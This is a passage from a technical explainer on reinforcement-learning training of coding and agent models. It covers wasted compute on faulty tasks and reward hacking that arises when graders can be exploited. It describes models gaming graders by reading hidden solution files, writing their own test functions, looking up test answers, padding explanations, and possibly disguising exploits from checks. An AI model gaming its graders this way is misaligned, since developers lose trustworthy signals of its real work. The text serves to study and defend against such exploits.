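Adding easy problems without guidance held back progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which a model keeps improving where it already earns rewards and stagnates elsewhere. The smaller share of hard problems in the training set could explain part of the effect, but not all of it, because in a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than a related one of similar difficulty. Barakat and colleagues were concerned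 about the reverse, that training on hard tasks would harm performance on easy ones. Their definition of interference is symmetric, so the same pair of tasks can cause either problem, depending on which task gets more weight.

What the model learns with guidance carries over to the original problems partly because the model revisits the opening steps. When Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat or rephrase those steps, it did better on the guided problems but worse on the unguided ones.

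POPE needs at least the opening steps of a correct solution to each hard problem. For the flight-booking agent, this might mean starting some attempts with the right flight already selected, leaving only the passenger details and payment. Qu and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, where the opening of a solution is just text. An agent's training environment would also have to reproduce the files, database entries and open pages that the skipped steps would have created.

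## Low pass rates caused by faulty tasks

A partial solution helps a model only if some complete solution would pass the grader, and the same condition applies to every rule that gives hard tasks more attempts or more weight. A fault in the grader or the environment can keep the success probability p near zero even for an agent that does the work correctly. Developers who use these rules usually take a low pass rate as a sign of difficulty, so they can mistake a faulty task for a hard one.

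### How a capable agent can fail

A test may require something unrelated to whether the work is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.

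Instructions may also leave out some of what the tests check. In another task from the same benchmark, the tests came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the description mentioned only one. Agents often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

Sometimes the infrastructure fails before the agent can do much. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on which all 18 attempts ended this way. A task can also break after its release, when a website or software package it relies on changes.

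Finally, the task author's reference solution may fail the grader. An agent might still find another way to pass, but nobody has shown that the task can be done.

Faults like these are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. When people checked 56 of these findings, 73% held up fully and 91% at least partly. The 25.7% includes tasks whose graders are too lenient, which raises pass rates.

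### Why more attempts do not reveal the cause

Suppose one task is beyond an agent's ability and another has a test that rejects every correct solution. Both have p = 0, so a thousand attempts at each will all fail. Each attempt adds another verdict from the same grader, which doesn't show whether the verdicts are right.

More attempts show whether early failures were bad luck. In *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026), 19.31% of the questions with no pass in the first eight attempts had one by the sixteenth. Another 0.43% had their first pass in the next eight attempts, and none did in the eight after that.

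Tasks that remain unsolved are more likely to be faulty. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in SWE-Gym, a collection of real software bugs used for training. Two language models examined each test that a fix had to pass. A test counted as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the instructions. The researchers then gave a 9-billion-parameter model 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at tasks it had failed eight times. Of the tasks it still couldn't solve, 79% had a faulty test, compared with 34% of those it solved at least once.

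A long run of failures is therefore a good reason to inspect a task. According to Anthropic, a task is usually broken if a frontier model has a pass@100 of 0% on it. But neither repeated failures nor a single pass is conclusive. In SWE-Gym, about a fifth of the tasks that stayed unsolved had no such fault, and a third of those that were eventually solved did.

Trying more agents has the same limitation. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 55 of its 500 tasks that no agent solved. Twelve of these needed at most ten changes in a single file. A short fix can still require a deep understanding of the project, so its length doesn't prove that the task is faulty.

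### The Terminal-Bench 3 audit

In September 2026, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues published an audit of tasks submitted for Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work. Of the 639 scored tasks in their archive, 125 had no "honest pass", meaning that no agent had passed in an ordinary attempt. Ordinary attempts excluded runs of the reference solution, runs with an empty solution, and runs in which the agent was told to pass by any means.

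They asked the following questions in order and gave each task the first label that applied:

| Check | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference solution fail? | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Did infrastructure cause at least half of the ordinary failures? | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| Is there firm evidence that an exploit can pass the grader? | Passable only through an exploit | 4 |
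| Did the reference solution pass every recorded run, with at least one run on record? | Plausible unsolved task | 78 |
| None of the above | Unsettled | 21 |

The order affects the counts. A task with both a broken reference solution and unreliable infrastructure appears only in the first row, so the count of eight infrastructure cases excludes such tasks. The threshold of one half matters less, since nearby values changed the labels of only one to three tasks.

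The evidence for the 78 plausible tasks is still weak. For 53 of them, the archive has only one run of the reference solution, which shows that the grader accepted one solution once. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also caution that failed attempts may have gone wrong during setup, before reaching the part that was supposed to be hard.

A reference solution also can't reveal missing instructions, because its author already knows the missing detail. Every SWE-Gym task had a reference fix that passed its tests, but in a sample of 512 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found tests that rejected other correct fixes in 74% of the tasks the model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. The share of tasks with such faults may be much lower among the 78, because reviewers vet Terminal-Bench tasks more closely than SWE-Gym's, but the audit's checks wouldn't detect them.

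The results do not describe the published benchmark either, since the first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0 had only 74 tasks, far fewer than the archive. But the archive does show that agents sometimes pass faulty tasks. Submissions that reviewers rejected as ambiguous had an average pass rate of 17%, and those rejected as broken or unpredictable averaged 18%. An allocation rule could easily treat these as difficult but learnable tasks.

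### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI published audits of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-Bench Pro in July. Their best-known results, 59.4% and about 30%, describe different samples.

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found material faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required a particular implementation or features the task description didn't mention. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

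OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that checked all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks, and five engineers per task reviewed them separately. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, a figure between the results of the two reviews.

| Review | Tasks reviewed closely | Judged faulty | Share of those reviewed | Share of the full set |
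|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, engineers | 138 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% of 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% of 731 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 286 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% of 731 |

The figures in the last column could be too low, because the reviewers would have missed any faults in tasks not selected for review. Some of the SWE-Bench Pro faults make tasks easier. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests", which can accept incomplete work.

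Repairing faulty tasks gives more direct evidence that the faults were causing failures. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a task about listing the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions didn't include the rule that agents should remove the ".app" ending. No agent the researchers tested had solved the task. After the researchers added the missing rule, all five systems they compared solved it.

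Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements to 154 SWE-Gym tasks, and the average number of passes in eight attempts rose by 2.1. The average stayed the same on 92 tasks that they measured again without editing. Even so, a repair doesn't make every unsolved task easy.

### How favouring hard tasks multiplies the waste

A rule that favours tasks with no passes can direct a large share of the compute to a small share of faulty tasks. Suppose a pool has 1,000 tasks, of which 50 (5%) are broken and impossible to pass, and the agent also never solves 75 working tasks. The broken tasks then make up 40% of the 125 it never solves.

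A developer has 10,000 attempts to spend, at the average price of $48 for the long agent tasks described earlier. If the never-solved tasks share their attempts equally, the spending on broken tasks is:

| Share of attempts given to never-solved tasks | Attempts at broken tasks | Share of budget | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (equal allocation) | 500 | 5% | $24,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 20% | $96,000 |
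| 100% | 4,000 | 40% | $192,000 |

Giving never-solved tasks half the budget quadruples the waste, and giving them the whole budget multiplies it by eight. In one training run, HORA gave 58% of its extra attempts to tasks with no pilot passes, so the middle row isn't extreme. The problem also grows if the rule drops tasks once the agent solves them. If the agent solves 25 of the 75 working tasks, half of the remaining tasks are broken.

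In Zhang and colleagues' SWE-Gym sample, faulty tasks were less concentrated among the never-solved tasks but much more common. About 28% of all tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes, as did 74% of the never-solved tasks. Sending every attempt to the never-solved tasks would therefore have multiplied the share of attempts made on faulty tasks by about 2.7.

### Why dropping never-solved tasks is not enough

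Developers can avoid much of this waste by removing every task the model never solves, but this also removes hard tasks that have no faults and keeps the faulty tasks that affect training most.

A fault that blocks every attempt wastes compute but doesn't teach the model anything wrong. A test that rejects only some correct solutions does more harm. One SWE-Gym task required a warning about an outdated input format without giving the wording, but its test accepted only the exact sentence from the original project. In one training group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced that sentence, and four others failed only because they had not, so training rewarded the model for matching the wording.

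Never-solved tasks with faulty tests accounted for only 0.9% of the groups that gave a learning signal. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved accounted for 19.5%, and a filter that removes never-solved tasks keeps all of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the consequences by training the same model on three sets of 512 tasks. The original and audited sets were similarly difficult, while the filtered set was easier. The scores below are pass@1, averaged over three training runs.

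| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, every model trained on the audited tasks gained more than every model trained on the original set. Models trained on the filtered set did not show this advantage. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the experiment used one small model and only three runs per training set. The audited set also had more tasks that were passable but had never been solved, so removing misleading tests may not explain the whole gain.

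### Checks and what they cost

Running the reference solution is the cheapest check because it usually needs no calls to a language model. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that, among tasks inspected for training a coding agent, about 2.5% had graders that applied the reference fix incorrectly. The check should be repeated to catch unreliable graders and tasks that break later. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) relied on rerunning the reference solution to find tasks broken by outside changes, because inexpensive AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had broken.

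An empty-solution run submits no work and should fail. If it passes, a pass by the reference solution proves nothing, because the grader may accept anything. Zhang and colleagues excluded two SWE-bench Verified tasks from their tests for this reason. The run requires little beyond grading, but it catches only the most lenient graders and cannot detect those that are too strict.

Reading failed attempts can reveal correct work that the grader rejected. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) recommends checking whether agents fail at the part the author expected to be hard, and treats several agents reaching the same "wrong" answer as a warning sign. He also suggests temporarily adding hints to the instructions. If an agent still fails after being told the method, the grader is worth checking.

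For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, checked repaired instructions by solving the task from them. This can reveal information missing from the instructions, which running the reference solution cannot.

AI auditors cost much less, but they make mistakes. Buchanan and colleagues' system flagged 71% of the tasks that Terminal-Bench's maintainers eventually repaired, and the maintainers repaired 57% of the tasks it flagged. Zhang and colleagues' audit cost at least $1.30 per task in language-model fees, not counting some of the agent runs. Even at ten times that price, auditing the 1,000 tasks in the illustration would cost $13,000, less than the $96,000 wasted when half the budget goes to never-solved tasks.

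Infrastructure faults need a different remedy. Terminal-Bench 4.0 ran tasks with ample computing resources, then set limits high enough not to affect the scores. It gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach, but this also lets an attempt that is making no progress run for longer.

A cap on attempts limits spending on faulty tasks that pass all these checks. With a cap of 32 attempts at $48 each, an impossible task can waste no more than $1,536. But a working task with p = 0.01 has a 72% chance of failing all 32 attempts, so discarding every task that reaches the cap would remove most working tasks this hard. It is better to pause sampling, inspect the task, and return it to the pool if it has no fault.

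## Exploited graders on hard tasks

A faulty grader can also pass attempts that should fail. The grader for the flight-booking task checks the database for the right reservation, so an agent with write access could pass by inserting the reservation directly, without booking or paying for anything. An attempt that passes without doing what the task asks is called an exploit. Reward hacking is when an agent learns to produce exploits through training.

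Spending more training compute on low-scoring tasks may encourage reward hacking. Agents rarely pass hard tasks honestly, but they can still exploit the grader because an exploit skips the hard part. With more attempts, an agent is more likely to find an exploit, and training then reinforces any attempt that passed.

### A worked example with a 1% exploit

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of passing through an exploit, however hard the task is.

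| Chance of an honest pass | Chance of any pass | Exploits as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 0 | 1% | 100% |

The last row matches the four tasks in the Terminal-Bench 3 audit that agents could pass only through an exploit.

The chance of finding the exploit at least once is 8% in 8 attempts and 47% in 64. If the chance of an honest pass is 0.1% per attempt, 64 attempts have only a 6% chance of including one, so the first pass that training reinforces will probably be an exploit.

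Moving attempts from easy tasks to hard ones raises the share of passes that are exploits across the whole batch, even though extra attempts at one task don't change that task's share. Suppose a developer divides 64 attempts between a task with a 50% chance of an honest pass and one with a 0.1% chance, and each attempt at either task has a 1% chance of passing through an exploit. An even split gives an average of about 16 honest passes and 0.64 exploits, so about 4% of passes are exploits. If the hard task gets 56 of the attempts, the average number of exploits is still 0.64, but honest passes fall to about four and the share of exploits rises to about 14%.

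GRPO also reinforces a pass more strongly when passes are rare. In a group of eight, a lone exploit gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.77 for an exploit alongside four legitimate passes. Training on pass@k widens this gap by giving hard tasks more weight. If this reinforcement raised the chance of an exploit from 1% to 10% per attempt, 57% of groups of eight would contain at least one.

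### Do agents exploit hard tasks more often?

The example assumes that the exploit rate stays the same as tasks get harder. Two benchmarks from May 2026 suggest that it rises.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in the puzzle games Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. Agents could read a file containing the solution or use a bug in the game's code. The researchers set five difficulty levels for each game, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each game ten times at every level, for a total of 750 games. For most models and games, the exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty.

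With only ten games per combination, an exploit rate of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the result for any one model on one game is weak evidence. The instructions also didn't forbid reading other files, and the benchmark counted opening the solution file as an exploit even if the agent was only looking around.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on longer jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. The hard versions had more data, misleading files and tighter limits on time and memory, but the available exploits were the same. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. These are some of the exploit rates:

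| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, from an average of 4.6% to 9.2%. Thaman ran 40 task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks per model, which is too few to establish small differences for one model. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, was not statistically significant. The fact that every model's rate rose is better evidence, but the models all faced the same tasks, so the 13 increases are not independent.

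If the exploit rate doubles to 2% on hard tasks and the chance of an honest pass is 1%, two thirds of passes are exploits, a larger share than in the worked example. But models can't always find an exploit. When Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle solution deeper in the file system, exploit rates fell. Two of the five models read the file every time when the instructions gave its location and never found it otherwise.

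Both benchmarks tested models that had already been trained. The results show that difficulty can make an agent more likely to try an exploit, but they don't show that training on hard tasks teaches it to do so.

### Training on easy and hard problems

In the most direct training experiment, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using language models as graders. Some of these graders accepted absurd answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before this training, the model solved the hard problems on about 17% of attempts and the easy ones on about 76%.

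The researchers compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. In the other five, no exploit took hold on either set. The graders accepted 14.7% of attempted exploits on both sets, so hard problems did not make them more lenient. But an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones because, as in the worked example, fewer other attempts in its group had passed.

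In the main runs, an exploit also took hold within 300 steps only if the starting model was expected to produce at least about two accepted examples of it among the 256 attempts in a step. This is about 0.75% of attempts, just under the 1% in the example. Each exploit that took hold had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. A single chance exploit on one task would therefore have had little effect in these runs, but an exploit that works on many tasks can accumulate rewards quickly.

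Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on the exploits because it almost never produced them otherwise. Three runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) examines how quickly exploits spread. Across 325 runs, the researchers trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on coding problems with known loopholes. In most runs, the instructions mentioned a test function without showing it, and a model could pass by writing its own version. They recorded the first training step at which at least half of all attempts were exploits.

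Larger groups could make exploitation start sooner. This supports the premise that more attempts find more exploits, but the comparison did not hold the number of attempts per step fixed, since a step with 64 attempts per problem used four times as many as one with 16. Exploitation also tended to start sooner when easy problems came first than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the exploits, but they did not test that explanation separately.

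The last premise, that training reinforces whatever passes, has strong support. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), five runs started from a model 56% of whose passing answers were wrong. After only 320 training attempts per run, the share of answers that passed had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### Exploitable tasks with high pass rates

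The main evidence against the argument comes from Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026, revised November 2026). Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write code changes that would pass a coding task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan counted a task as exploitable if a passing change behaved differently from the official fix on extra inputs. In the first of three runs, 28 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks met this standard.

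Rajan then used the published results of 134 coding systems to compare these tasks with others that people had rated equally difficult. The systems passed the exploitable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often. A rule that directs compute to low-scoring tasks would therefore tend to give the exploitable tasks fewer attempts.

Tests that nobody can pass, honestly or otherwise, explain most of that gap more simply than cheating does. Tasks with such tests get low scores and don't count as exploitable. The 32 tasks that Claude could pass at all, which included the 28 exploitable ones, had nearly the same advantage, 27.1 points. When Rajan combined three runs of the attack and compared exploitable tasks only with other passable ones, a modest difference remained (p = 0.014). Claude had also seen part of the official fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without it, Claude found fewer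 exploitable tasks, and their 5.9-point advantage could easily have been due to chance.

Both findings can hold because a task's pass rate includes its exploits. Consider three tasks:

| Task | Honest passes | Exploits | Pass rate | Exploits as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common exploit | 20% | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| Rare exploit, easy task | 50% | 1% | 51% | 2% |
| Rare exploit, hard task | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% | 91% |

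A rule that favours pass rates below 10% has the advantage of giving few attempts to the task with the common exploit, but it gives many to the hard task, where almost every pass is an exploit. Rajan compares tasks with different graders, while the argument about hard tasks concerns honest success becoming rarer as the exploit stays the same.

The task with the common exploit may still do more damage. In 100 attempts, it yields about 40 exploits, compared with one from the hard task, and GRPO's larger advantage for a rare pass is far too small to offset that difference. Low-score targeting could therefore reduce reward hacking overall if most of a developer's exploitable tasks have common exploits. It is more likely to increase reward hacking if the same rare exploit works on many hard tasks.

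For the rule to protect against an exploit, the exploit must also be common before training starts. If training raises the hard task's exploit rate from 1% to 40%, its pass rate will rise sharply, and a developer who tracks only pass rates would think the task had become easy. The rule will then direct compute to other tasks, but the model will already have learned the exploit.

Difficulty is a poor substitute for inspecting graders directly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 16 answers per task from an untrained model to estimate how often each task's tests accepted wrong code. This estimate correlated at 0.80 with the reward that training later gave to false passes, and at 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. In the one model family checked exhaustively, about half of that reward went to code that was really wrong. But leaky tests don't always do much harm. In a preregistered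 training comparison on short Python problems, cited by Rajan, they changed held-out results by only 0.20 points.

### Checking rare passes before training on them

When passes are rare, developers can inspect them without inspecting most attempts. If a task has a pass rate of 1.1%, 1,000 attempts produce about 11 passes. Those attempts cost $48,000 at the average of $48 per attempt for the long agent tasks described earlier, so having engineers carefully review the passes would add little to the total cost.

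For code, Rajan runs each change that passes the tests on extra inputs, runs the official fix on the same inputs, and compares the results. He applied this to the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, whose developers had kept each example because its code passed the tests. Of 873 changes that differed from the official fix, 169 behaved differently from it on an input mentioned in the task description. A language model judged 60 of these (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong. One of the 60 detected the random numbers used by the tests and looked up the answers in a table. Writing the comparisons cost about five cents per change in model fees.

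A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 to be wrong, so the true number is uncertain. No person labelled the cases. Many alternative fixes were harmless, so a fix that differs from the official one should be reviewed, not automatically rejected.

On very hard tasks, even an accurate check may leave a large share of exploits among the accepted passes. Suppose a check catches 90% of exploits and wrongly rejects 5% of honest passes. If the chance of an honest pass is 50% and the exploit rate is 1%, only 0.2% of the remaining passes are exploits. If the chance of an honest pass is 0.1% and the exploit rate is still 1%, exploits make up 51% of the remaining passes. Rare passes on hard tasks therefore need a stricter check than ordinary passes.

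Deng and colleagues warn that a model may learn to disguise its exploits from the check if the check affects its reward. Keeping a separate check that never affects training helps reveal whether this has happened.

### Repairing graders

Fixing the grader removes an exploit for every later attempt. Thaman moved grading outside the agent's environment, restricted access to files, verified intermediate steps and randomised some of their outputs. Together, these changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the agents' task completion rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Moving and tightening the grader was the most effective single change, but it alone reduced the exploit rate only to 3.8%.

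A careless repair can make a lenient grader too strict. In Rajan's study, 65 of the 105 new tests that a language model wrote to block exploits rejected the official fix. Another language model reported that one set of tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Developers should therefore run each new test to check that it passes the reference solution and fails the exploit. Rajan later produced tests that met this standard for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM training data.

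Even well-maintained graders can have loopholes. Rajan found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired benchmark described earlier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models as graders. One agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the other on 92%. Training against the more accurate grader reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

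Developers with many graders can start with the exploits most likely to spread. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting model produced each exploit by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the one with the highest product did so first. The acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in only six of those runs. This method requires a list of possible exploits, so it can't identify one that nobody has thought of.

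### Limiting attempts

Capping the number of attempts reduces the chance of finding an exploit, but also the chance of an honest pass. In the worked example, going from 64 attempts to eight cuts the chance of an exploit from 47% to 8%. At an honest success probability of 0.1% per attempt, it also cuts the chance of an honest pass from 6% to under 1%. The cap has to cover the whole training run, because ten groups of eight attempts together have a 55% chance of finding the exploit.

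Raising the chance of honest success reduces the share of passes that come from exploits. If a hint, such as the partial solutions Qu and colleagues used for mathematics, raised that chance from 0.1% to 10%, exploits would fall from 91% of passes to 9%, provided the hint did not also make the exploit easier.

Another option is to change the order of the training tasks. Deng and colleagues used a simulation fitted to earlier runs to choose four orderings of the same coding problems. In real training, exploits took about twice as long to appear in half of all attempts as they did with four standard orderings. Before that point, the models also solved slightly more problems without exploiting the grader. The delay gives developers more time to stop a run or repair its grader, but reordering the tasks doesn't fix the loophole.

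### Tracking honest success on held-out tests

Developers can look for exploits that get past these measures by testing the model on tasks and graders not used in training. If the training pass rate rises while held-out success stays flat or falls, they should inspect recent passing attempts. Hard tasks need their own held-out set, since gains on easy tasks can hide a loss on hard ones.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two scores can diverge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, a task for which a program can calculate exactly which reasons matter. One lenient grader checked that the reasons were sufficient but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one run its score from the lenient grader reached 0.94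 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact score raised the true score to an average of 0.87. In ten repetitions with other software and settings, training with the lenient grader always led to a lower true score than training with the exact score, but the difference was smaller and not always statistically significant.

The held-out score must also penalise the exploit. On real access policies, the padding model had the highest overall score of any version because the formula rewarded citing nearly everything, but its precision, the share of cited reasons that were relevant, was tied for the lowest.
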